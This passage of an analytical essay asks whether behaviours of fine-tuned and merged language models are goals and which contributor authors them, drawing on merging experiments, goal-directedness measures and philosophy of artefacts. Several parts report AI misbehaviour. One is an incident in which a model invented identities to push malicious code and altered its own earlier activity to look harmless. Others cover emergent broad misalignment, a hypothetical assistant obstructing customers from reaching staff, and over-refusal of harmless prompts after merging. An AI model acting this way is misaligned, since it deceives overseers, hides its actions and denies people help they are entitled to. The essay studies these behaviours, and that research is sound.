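Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to the sizes of the two task vectors. The vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their directions hardly conflict. Their cosine similarity is 0.011, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). But the refusal vector is four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, so the researchers argue that it dominates the merge.

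For example, if the refusal vector is (1, 0) and the grading vector, a quarter as long, is (0, 0.25), their average is (0.5, 0.125), which has a length of about 0.515. Its cosine with the refusal vector is 0.5/0.515, or 0.97, and its cosine with the grading vector is 0.125/0.515, or 0.24. The merged change therefore points almost entirely in the direction of refusal. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) prove in *DisTaC* that, in general, if the shorter of two orthogonal vectors is δ times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the longer and δ/√(1 + δ²) with the shorter.

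However, the cosines don't show that averaging keeps exactly half of each vector, cutting the refusal vector from 1 to 0.5 and the grading vector from 0.25 to 0.125. In a plain average, the grading part would still be 0.125 if the refusal vector were ten times longer or didn't exist, but a long refusal vector could outweigh the grading vector's effect. Suppose half the grading vector makes a grade somewhat more likely as the model's answer to a harmful prompt, while half the refusal vector makes an apology much more likely. The model would then apologise. Alternatively, half the grading vector may be too little to produce grades, whatever else is in the merge. Choudhary and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by adding half the grading vector to the base model on its own, but they did not report such a test.

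Length matters more directly in TIES, though only the choice of sign clearly favours the longer vector. Choudhary and colleagues think that trimming and averaging favour it too, but as Yadav and colleagues describe the method, trimming keeps the same share of each vector, and averaging gives equal weight to all changes with the winning sign. The refusal vector determined the sign in 73.5% of the conflicts. The grading vector determined it in the other 26.5% and kept its own sign wherever there was no conflict, yet the merged model gave almost no correct grades.

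The researchers did try to reduce the difference in length. They retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, which left far fewer large changes in its parameters, and repeated the merges:

| Merge with matched data | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% |

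If length were the main cause, grading should have recovered, but under plain averaging it fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%. It improved only under DARE-TIES, where it was still far below the original 77.0% and the refusal rate fell to about that of the base model. So in that merge both contributors lost most of what they had added. Choudhary and colleagues regard the rerun as causal support for their explanation, but admit that the retrained model also refused less often before merging (77.0% instead of 88.0%). They also did not report the length of the new refusal vector, so some difference in length may have remained.

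Attention heads are the components of the model that pass information between different positions in a text. Of the 30 heads that only the grading model needed, 13 were still necessary after plain averaging, compared with 14 of the 17 that only the refusal model needed. With matched data, this imbalance mostly disappeared, but both behaviours still deteriorated. Length may therefore explain which contributor loses most better than it explains why so much is lost.

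Yoshida and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly, in models that classify images. They trained one of eight models with a learning rate ten times higher than the others, which made its task vector five to seven times as long. Average accuracy across the eight tasks fell from 70.4% to 63.6% when they merged the models by adding the vectors, and from 74.0% to 59.1% when they used TIES. When they shortened the long vector and briefly retrained the resulting model to imitate the original, accuracy recovered to 70.0% and 73.1%. A difference in length can clearly do damage, but the damage here was much smaller than in the merge case, even though the difference in length was larger.

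A contributor's work can vanish from a merge even when the other contributor's vector is no longer than theirs. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, took models fine-tuned to give bad medical or financial advice and merged them with a harmless adapter scaled to the same length. In an equal mix, almost none of the bad advice was left, though giving bad advice is a different kind of trait from grading.

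The merge results all come from one small model, one pair of fine-tunes and equal weights. Another weighting might have kept both behaviours, and larger models might behave differently. The case is good evidence that an ordinary merge can keep one contributor's work and lose another's, but its percentages are weak evidence about merges in general. The length of a vector also depends on technical choices such as the learning rate, so a contributor whose trait dominates a merge did not necessarily want it more than the others wanted theirs.

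### What happens to safety in other merges

Early research mostly treated safety as something a merge might damage. In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hasan Hammoud and colleagues showed that a single misaligned model can make a merge of otherwise aligned models unsafe. They proposed generating safety data and using it to choose the weights of each merge.

Newer results are more mixed. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merged models from three open-weight bases. To each base they added either a harmless mathematics fine-tune or an "uncensored" one, whose makers had removed its refusals, and they varied the merging method and the weight. They then gave every model 400 harmful requests and counted how often it complied:

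| Base model | Before merging | With mathematics | With uncensored fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

On the first two bases, the mathematics fine-tune's apparent safety gain at every weight was mostly an artefact of how the automated judges scored requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On Mistral, which was weakly aligned to begin with, the mathematics fine-tune did about as much harm as the uncensored one. Someone who trains a model on mathematics may therefore help to make a merge unsafe, depending on how thoroughly the base developer did the safety training. The merging method mattered very little, as results from the four methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. In the merge case, by contrast, the choice of method decided whether any grading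 survived.

Merging can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety from fine-tuning and improves performance on the new task. But the effect depends on which models are merged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges of instruction-tuned models with their bases, which had not had that training. As the share of the base increased, scores on a test of toxic language got worse, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base alone. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the way the parameters are combined, because a model halfway between two others in its parameters need not be halfway between them in its behaviour.

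### Whether a merge can keep, hide or create a trait

Zhou and Rodolà's experiments come closest to testing what happens to a trait that no contributor chose. Training on bad medical or financial advice had made their models broadly misaligned, like the models in the insecure-code case. When the researchers merged a medical model with a financial one, the merged model kept 83% to 96% of this broad misalignment at every weighting they tried. An equal mix kept 95% on a Qwen model and 92% on a Llama model. When they instead merged a misaligned model with a harmless adapter in equal parts, the result kept 1% or less.

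Two contributors who work on different subjects and never meet can each introduce the same unwanted trait, and merging their models will not dilute it. It would be pointless for Olga to look for a single model to blame, because replacing either one with the other would not remove the trait.

Merging can also hide a problem, because broad misalignment faded faster than narrow bad advice as the share of the harmless adapter grew. In one Qwen merge where the harmless adapter had a 40% share, the model kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà found a significant difference in this direction in 22 of 28 comparisons and none in the opposite direction. Someone who checked such a merge with general questions might conclude that it was safe and use it to answer patients. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, so fully fine-tuned models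 may behave differently.

There is less evidence on whether merging can create a trait that neither model had. Zhou and Rodolà studied "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Two oracles had each learned a different task, and a third had learned both together. They tested all three on a task none had practised, discovering a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, and the other two at most 9.5%. Merging those two raised the success rate to at most 12.6%. This seems to be because a weighted sum of two task vectors must lie in the plane they span, and the best such sum accounted for only 37% of the squared length of the joint model's task vector.

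This shows that merging is no substitute for training on both tasks, at least for this ability. A merge could still produce new behaviour, because two old tendencies can have a new effect together. The persistence of Ruth's version and the reluctance of Karim's to transfer a call might each be harmless alone but together keep an insurer's customer from ever reaching the staff. Alternatively, both versions may already have tended to keep people in the conversation, in which case Olga's merge would have preserved that shared trait. She could find out by asking each version for a human's telephone number before merging them.

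## Deciding whether a trait is a goal

If Olga asks both versions for a human's telephone number and neither gives it, she will know where the trait came from but not whether it is a goal. Both versions might be steering customers away from the staff. Or both might have learned not to print telephone numbers, perhaps because somebody deleted them from the training data for privacy. In that case the model does not have the goal of keeping customers away from staff, so there is no such goal to attribute to anyone, though the customer who lost £4,000 has the same complaint either way.

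Some philosophers would deny that the assistant could have goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the enactivist view, which grounds agency in the organisation of living things and so excludes current language models. The philosopher Christian List allows an agent to be made of anything, as long as it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. The sense of "goal" used here demands less than either view. Someone who thinks no model is an agent still needs to know whether the assistant will find another excuse when the first one fails.

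### Three tests

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever that is the most effective way to predict what it does, a strategy he called the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the stance applies to people, animals and machines, and that adopting it implies nothing about what the system is like inside. But it is only worth adopting if it predicts better than a simpler description. "The assistant loses forms with an apostrophe in the surname" predicts exactly which forms disappear. "The assistant wants to stop the O'Briens from claiming" predicts this too, but it also wrongly predicts that the assistant will obstruct them in some other way once an engineer has fixed the apostrophes.

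The stance is harder to apply to language models than to animals, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). If a dog runs to the kitchen, we can assume it wants food and infer that it believes there is some in the kitchen. With a language model, we are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, so many combinations of the two would explain the same behavior. In a plain conversation, the model also only produces text, so we have no separate actions to check its statements against.

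A second test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system changes its means. Psychologists separate goals from habits in a similar way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) notes that a habit is relatively insensitive to the value of its outcome, whereas goal-directed behaviour depends on it. In a typical experiment, researchers teach a rat to press a lever for food and then let it eat its fill. If the rat keeps pressing as before, it is acting from habit. So a system with a goal should find another way when someone blocks the usual one, and should stop when the outcome no longer matters.

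The remaining test is to look inside the system for a representation of the outcome and check that altering it alters the behaviour. Finding the representation isn't enough, because a model can represent something without acting on it. Finding that the relevant parts of the network are still in use isn't enough either. In the merge case, Choudhary and colleagues found that every merged model still needed 49% to 65% of the attention heads that the grading model had needed, yet most of the grading was gone.

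### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps:

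1. Choose a decision (left or right) and an outcome that the mouse might care about, and give the outcome a utility *U*, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how a mouse with this utility would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. This means taking the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β*U*). At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes.
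3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. The probability of going towards the cheese is e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
4. Calculate the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to what the mouse does: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the corresponding figure for random guessing, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the measure reflects how much the utility helps to predict the behaviour, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

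The same arithmetic can help to separate a goal from a habit. Suppose that half of the insurer's test customers ask for the number during the day, when the staff answer the telephone, and half at night, when nobody does. At night, giving out the number can't connect anyone, so a goal of keeping customers from the staff provides no reason to withhold it, and predicts both replies equally. A habit of withholding the number predicts the same behaviour at all hours. Two possible assistants would score as follows:

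| What the assistant does | Score for "keep customers from the staff" | Score for "withhold the number" |
|---|---|---|
| Always withholds the number | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Always withholds it by day, half the time at night | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The habit describes the first assistant better, and the goal describes the second one better. But the score of 0.69 is not evidence of a goal. Any system that responds in a fixed way perfectly fits the "goal" of giving those responses, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on its own text. The measure is informative only when applied to effects beyond the system's own actions, and a low score may mean that nobody measured the right effect. The measure can also require too much computation for large systems, and the researchers tried it only in a small simulated grid.

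### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

In one of those trials, a program had to reach a target without falling off a cliff, and the researchers widened the target from one square to as many as four. The program's score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour. The program always went to the nearest target squares, so the best-fitting goal included only those squares and was narrower than the true goal.

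Means and ends are also hard to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its behaviour looks at least as directed at the earlier outcome as at the later one. If the assistant's goal is to shorten the queues, and it can do so only by keeping customers from the staff, its behaviour will be at least as good evidence for the goal "keep customers from the staff" as for "shorten the queues". This matters for attribution because the insurer did want shorter queues.

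As with the tennis player, we can describe the mouse's goal more specifically, since the mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese. Failure to get cheese is ambiguous too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that in a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese may wander about just like one that doesn't.

Further tests can rule out some candidate goals. If a customer wants to end the chat without speaking to anybody, an assistant that aims to keep conversations going should try to keep them talking, while one that aims to protect the staff should say goodbye. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent saw everything, acted optimally and behaved consistently in new environments, and if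 the experimenters could design those environments freely. They doubt that these conditions hold for language models. Anyone trying to trace a goal to a contributor should therefore expect to compare the contributors' purposes with several possible goals.

### How language models pursue the goals they receive

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues first measured how well a model did each part of a task separately. Their score is the model's improvement over random behaviour, divided by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used the abilities it had shown. For example, if random stacking gives a 15 cm tower and the model's abilities would allow a 17 cm tower, but it builds one of 16 cm, the score is 0.5.

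Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on simulated blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the ranking reflects something stable about each model. However, the researchers measured only how fully the models pursued goals given in the prompt. A model that took too few measurements may have been following a habit of brevity left over from earlier fine-tuning, and such leftover habits are what matter when contributors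 don't coordinate.

Arghal and colleagues may have seen a leftover of this kind. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate small grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance, and when it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key. But when they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

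The researchers also looked for the model's internal picture of the grid. A small network trained on the model's internal activity could identify about 70% of the squares. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so many of the mistakes may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. The evidence that this picture causes the model's moves is weaker, because in preliminary trials altering the activity in single layers had no effect on the moves, and only altering all the layers at once did.

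More recent models can be much more resourceful. Fourie recounts an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed after a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The model was clearly changing its means in pursuit of an outcome, and it devised those means itself, although the testers had supplied the goal.

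### Whether models' preferences are coherent

A model could also have preferences that nobody gave it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing it to vary randomly around an average. For example, if two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

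Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which presumably no contributor had intended.

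The method may exaggerate the strength of the models' preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended, they did so in between 48.2% and 100% of cases. Choices can also depend on the language of the question. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 dilemmas and found that translating the dilemmas into English reversed two to six of a model's choices. These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles, because a ranking can be consistent and still depend on irrelevant details. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for financial choices, where having few cycles did not guarantee that a model ignored economically irrelevant details.

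A model's inconsistent choices may come from several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares a model to a group of voters. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although every voter is consistent. Ruth's and Karim's aims could likewise both persist in Olga's model without combining into one goal.

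A model can also state a preference without having to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. The models tended to choose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, many of which the researchers could not easily trace to training objectives. The researchers also mention a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence.

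The evidence for stable preferences is therefore fairly good, but a preference is not yet a goal. If a model is offered two lists and picks the shorter one, this doesn't show that it would take any steps to get a shorter list. Of these results, the answers to open questions come closest to showing that preferences guide behaviour, but each required only a single reply.

### Whether inconsistent behaviour rules out a goal

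If a model misbehaves differently every time, it may not be pursuing a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error (squared bias plus variance). Incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and close to 1 for a model whose errors vary with no consistent direction.

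They ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, usually at least 30 times on each question or programming task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This held even among attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because harder questions often take longer reasoning. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

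That conclusion goes further than the measurements. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the measure is a proportion, so a model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance counts as highly incoherent, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions.

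Attribution is also difficult because a system with a goal should vary its means, so variation counts against a goal only when the outcome varies too. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the content of the answers varied. By that measure, the insurer's assistant would look inconsistent because its excuses keep changing, even though it is perfectly consistent in whether the customer reaches the staff.

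### The insecure-code case

A goal of harming people doesn't explain well when the models give harmful answers. Somebody who wanted to hurt people would have no reason to do it more often when the answer had to fit a Python template, or to refuse to give a recipe for napalm. If the model instead sometimes answers as a malicious character would, especially when the prompt resembles its training data, we would expect both the harmful answers and where they occur. The models also gave misaligned answers to only a small share of the general questions, but this is a weaker objection. It doesn't by itself rule out a goal, since a mouse that finds the cheese four times in five may still want it.

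The internal evidence supports the same conclusion, because the "toxic persona" feature that steers the models represents a kind of character, not an outcome they are trying to reach. The broad misalignment is therefore a trait, but nobody has shown that it is a goal. The usual test questions are unlikely to show this, because the model gives only a single reply and has no obstacle to work around. If such a model had a long task and found new ways to do damage whenever someone blocked the old ones, it would have a goal in the sense used here, even if it were only keeping up a character.

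### The owl case

The preference for owls is not a goal. The model's answers, including their disappearance when the researchers removed the system prompt, can be explained by a greater tendency to say "owl" when someone asks it to name an animal. The internal difference passed down the lineage does affect behaviour, but it has only been shown to affect the choice of a word. To suggest a goal, the model's behaviour would have to go beyond naming owls, for example by turning conversations about other subjects towards them or accepting a tedious task in order to write about them.

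### The merge case

Refusing is harder to classify because it might serve to prevent harm. The merged models refused more harmless prompts than the base model did, and since these refusals prevented nothing, they look like a habit. But a system that wanted to prevent harm and was bad at recognising it would make the same mistakes, and the merged models had also lost most of their ability to grade harm. The method that Arghal and colleagues used for the grids could help distinguish these explanations. The refusals would at least fit the goal of preventing harm only if the model's internal activity represented the refused prompts as harmful.

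Without such a test, it is better to call the refusals a habit than a goal. Fine-tuning taught the refusal model to refuse a certain kind of prompt, and a habit of refusing similar prompts explains everything that Choudhary and colleagues observed. If the model also had the goal of preventing harm, it should behave differently in cases that nobody has checked. It should answer when a refusal would itself be dangerous, as when someone has just mixed two cleaning products and asks whether the fumes are poisonous. When a user already has the dangerous instructions, it should try something other than refusing, such as giving a warning. A model with only the habit would refuse in both cases. The people who fine-tune a model to refuse may well want to prevent harm, but the model can learn to refuse without acquiring that goal.

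## Testing whether the goal belongs to a single contributor

Suppose that further tests, such as asking for the telephone number by day and at night, show that the insurer's assistant has the goal of keeping customers away from the staff. To be the goal's author, a contributor must have wanted that outcome, and their wanting it must explain why the assistant pursues it. The first condition is fairly easy to check, since we can ask Ruth, Karim, Olga and the insurer what they wanted. The second is harder, because people's purposes can get into the things they make in several ways.

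Philosophers have mostly worked on the related question of what gives an artefact its purpose. A can opener has a purpose but no goal, since it does nothing to open the can unless someone turns the handle, while a guard dog has both. The insurer's assistant has the purpose of dealing with claims and a goal that works against that purpose. A theory of purposes therefore can't by itself identify the author of a goal, but it helps show what would have to be true of Ruth or Olga for the assistant to be carrying out her purpose.

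### What the designer had in mind

The most familiar view is that an artefact's purpose is whatever its maker meant it to do. Risto Hilpinen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999), holds that every artefact has at least one author. The object's existence and some of its properties must depend on the author's intention to make a certain kind of thing. The object must also fit at least one description in that intention, such as "chair", and the author must accept that it does.

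The relevant evidence on this account is whatever reveals the maker's thinking, such as drawings, lists of parts or, in Ruth's case, her choice of transcripts and the description she posted with her model. Neither the transcripts nor the description concerns insurance staff or telephones. Hilpinen also separates what a maker intends from whatever else the work produces. A tailor who makes a coat cuts the cloth deliberately but doesn't intend to make the scraps. On this account, the assistant's goal is likewise an unintended by-product of Ruth's work.

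Authorship comes in degrees, and Hilpinen takes four from the thirteenth-century philosopher St Bonaventure. A scribe copies a text, a compiler puts other people's texts together, a commentator adds some explanation, and an author writes mainly new work. Ruth and Karim look like commentators on the base model, and Olga looks like a compiler. But a compiler's book contains only the texts that went into it, whereas Olga's merge may behave in ways that neither original file did.

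Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie an artefact's function to a use plan, a series of actions for achieving something with it. Beth Preston describes their theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current *Artifact* entry, which replaced Hilpinen's. On their account, the designer devises the plan, has grounds for believing that the object's physical capacities will make it work, and passes it on to users. This helps show what goes wrong when strangers build a model. Ruth's plan was for tutoring, and it was lost in the merge. Olga passed on a test score, which isn't a plan for anything, so the insurer had to make its own. Nobody had good grounds for believing that the merged model would handle claims well, and hiding the telephone number wasn't part of any contributor's plan or the insurer's.

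Deborah Johnson gives designers a larger role in *Computer systems* (2006). She argues that a computer system has no mental states and can't be a moral agent, but that it carries its designers' intentions because they built it to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Users then run it for their own purposes. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson makes the same argument about a program that spreads a worm across the internet and learns better ways of breaking into computers. The designer and the user may no longer know exactly what the program does, but Johnson concludes from this only that they are taking a risk.

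Johnson is right that such programs don't act alone, but in both examples somebody chose the outcome. The landmine's designers wanted it to explode under whoever stepped on it, and the worm's maker wanted it to get into computers and left it to learn only how to do so. The contributors to the insurer's assistant didn't choose the outcome. Their intentions explain why the assistant exists and why it is so persistent, but none of them matches the assistant's goal. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) goes further than Johnson and holds that designers predetermine the beliefs and desires behind a machine's choices. If a model's tendencies count as desires, the insecure-code experiment is a counterexample, because the result surprised its designers.

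Preston thinks that this view of artefacts exaggerates how much designers control. She calls it Centralized Control, the idea that somebody has a complete plan in mind and making the object just means carrying it out. According to Allen's review of her book *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, Preston objects that skilled makers improvise constantly and get their plans from the objects and habits around them. Most making is also collaborative, with no master intention behind it, and when the designer, producer and user want different things, it is unclear whose intention should count.

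This describes Olga's model rather well. But Preston is criticising the idea that makers' intentions determine what an artefact is for. Her criticism doesn't rule out the narrower claim that if someone did want a particular outcome, and got it by working towards it, they are its author.

### What people kept the thing for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account on which a thing can have a purpose that no one had in mind. On his account, a thing's function is F if the thing is there because it does F, and F results from its being there. In an example from *Function and Teleology*, windscreen wipers are on a car because they can remove water. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

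*Functional explanation* objects that Wright's formula is too weak. A pebble in a stream might prop up a larger stone, whose weight keeps the pebble from washing away. The pebble is there because it props up the stone, and the stone stays up because the pebble is there, yet nobody would call propping up the stone the pebble's function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan avoids the problem in her 1984 theory by requiring a history of copying and selection, which the pebble lacks. In Buller's formulation of this kind of theory, a trait has the function of producing an effect only if it was selected over alternatives because it produced that effect.

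The evidence that a tendency has a function in Millikan's sense is its history, not anybody's thoughts, and open-weight models can have the right sort of history. Chat models that keep people talking might get better ratings, and people might download the best-rated models, fine-tune them and merge them. After a few rounds, many models would keep people talking because people had copied earlier models that did. The tendency would then have a function, even if nobody who rated, downloaded or merged the models ever wanted it.

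However, one has to show that the selection was for this trait. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* something from selection *for* it. If a toy sorts balls through smaller and smaller holes, and the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects for size, not colour. Olga kept her merge because it scored well on a public test. If keeping customers away from the staff did not raise the score, she selected a model with that goal without selecting for the goal.

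New inventions complicate this account, because the first can opener had no ancestors. Millikan answers that an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, and whatever the intention produces takes on that function. A new can opener is therefore for opening cans even if it doesn't work. But a goal that first appears in Olga's merge has no history and nobody intended it, so it gets no function from either source.

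### What people use it for now

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Daniel Dennett (1990) argues that inventors have no special authority over what their inventions are for, and are just users who know more than most. If other people find a better use for an invention, the inventor's intention is only of historical interest. The best evidence of an object's purpose is what it would be good at. For example, the Antikythera mechanism, an assembly of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was almost certainly a model of the planets, because it would have been an accurate one.

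Dennett describes a drinks machine with a device for accepting American quarters, which he calls a two-bitser. When a coin of the right size and weight goes in, the device enters a certain state, and if the coin is a fake, we call this a mistake. Suppose the machine is then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight. Either coin still puts the device in that state, but its owners now want balboas, so accepting an American quarter is now the mistake. Since nothing inside the device has changed, which of its responses are errors must depend on what people are using it for.

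The insurer is like the Panamanian owners because it uses a tutor's persistence to handle claims. Both the insurer and its customers use the assistant to answer claims, so its behaviour with the telephone number is an error. But if the managers noticed the shorter queues and decided to use the assistant to keep people off the telephone, the same behaviour would mean the assistant was working properly.

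Dennett also discusses a robot whose design has changed in response to its surroundings, in ways its designers didn't foresee and can no longer decipher. Other people may then interpret the robot better than its designers can, and the same seems true of a model that strangers have modified several times. But Dennett's critics cite research in psychology and archaeology to argue that people can't interpret artefacts precisely without considering what the makers intended. Dennett also holds that when two interpretations are equally well supported, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

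Attribution is also difficult because people can give a trait a purpose without having helped cause it. The owners in Panama didn't make the two-bitser respond to coins of that weight, and the insurer didn't make the assistant persistent.

### Authorship without understanding

Karim could be the author of a goal in his model without knowing how the model works inside, like the makers of the Go program. Animal breeding shows how this is possible, since breeders can select for a trait without knowing the biology that produces it.

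From every litter, a breeder of guard dogs keeps the puppies that challenge strangers at the gate, breeds from them, and sells the others as pets. After twenty years, her dogs bark at a stranger, block the path if barking fails, and run round to the back if the stranger tries the other entrance. In the sense used here, they have the goal of keeping strangers out. She wanted that outcome, and the dogs pursue it because she chose their ancestors for it, so she is the goal's author, however much or little she knows about nerves or genes.

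The philosopher Karen Neander defends a similar view of artefacts in general. According to Preston's encyclopedia entry, she thinks it is enough that a designer believes or hopes something will have the desired effect and selects it for that purpose.

The breeder can be the author of her dogs' guarding even though she only strengthened a tendency to defend territory that wolves had long before anyone bred them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber makes a related observation about seedless grapes. Growers want grapes without seeds, but the fruit still spreads the plant by attracting animals, which are now people who grow new vines from old ones. The wolves explain part of the dogs' behaviour, but they had no purpose of guarding the breeder's yard, so they are not rival authors. In the same way, a fine-tuner who deliberately brings out a character that the base model already contained can be the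 author of what that character then does.

A more serious problem is that the breeder can select only for what she sees. Suppose her brother-in-law always played the stranger and always wore the same padded coat. The dogs may have learned to keep out only people in padded coats, so a burglar in a suit could walk past them. The breeder is the author of the dogs' goal only to the extent that it matches hers, and she may not find out about a mismatch until a burglar comes. A contributor who checks a model on a narrow set of prompts runs the same risk.

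### When the goal itself was unforeseen

Now suppose the dogs also start preventing children from leaving the yard, which the breeder never intended. If she doesn't notice, she is not the author of this goal, even though she chose every dog herself and her breeding caused it.

If she notices and begins to favour the puppies that do it best, because parents will pay more for them, she becomes the author of the goal in later litters, though not of how it began. But if she notices, dislikes it and still breeds from the same dogs because they are otherwise excellent, the goal is not hers, even though she may be at fault for tolerating it. The difference is whether the trait affected her choice. It did in the first case, because she would have kept other puppies if these hadn't minded the children.

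Hilpinen's conditions allow such a change of mind, because they concern the maker's final intentions, which can change during the work. A painter may decide to keep an accidental splash, which makes its presence in the finished picture deliberate. Olga could have done something similar if she had discovered the assistant's goal, liked it and posted the merge for that reason, but she barely tried the model and so had no chance to.

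### Orders that nobody designed

People who keep crossing a forest along the same line eventually make a path that nobody planned. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought much of social life came about this way. The title of his essay *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967) comes from a phrase Adam Ferguson used two centuries earlier about the institutions of nations. Hayek criticises the ancient Greek habit of dividing everything into the natural and the artificial, because "artificial" can mean either that people's actions produced something or that somebody designed it, and a language is artificial only in the first sense.

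The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* quotes Hayek as saying that people once believed some genius had invented language and morals. The Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL #18* lists law, writing and money among his other examples, and gives the division of labour as the best modern one.

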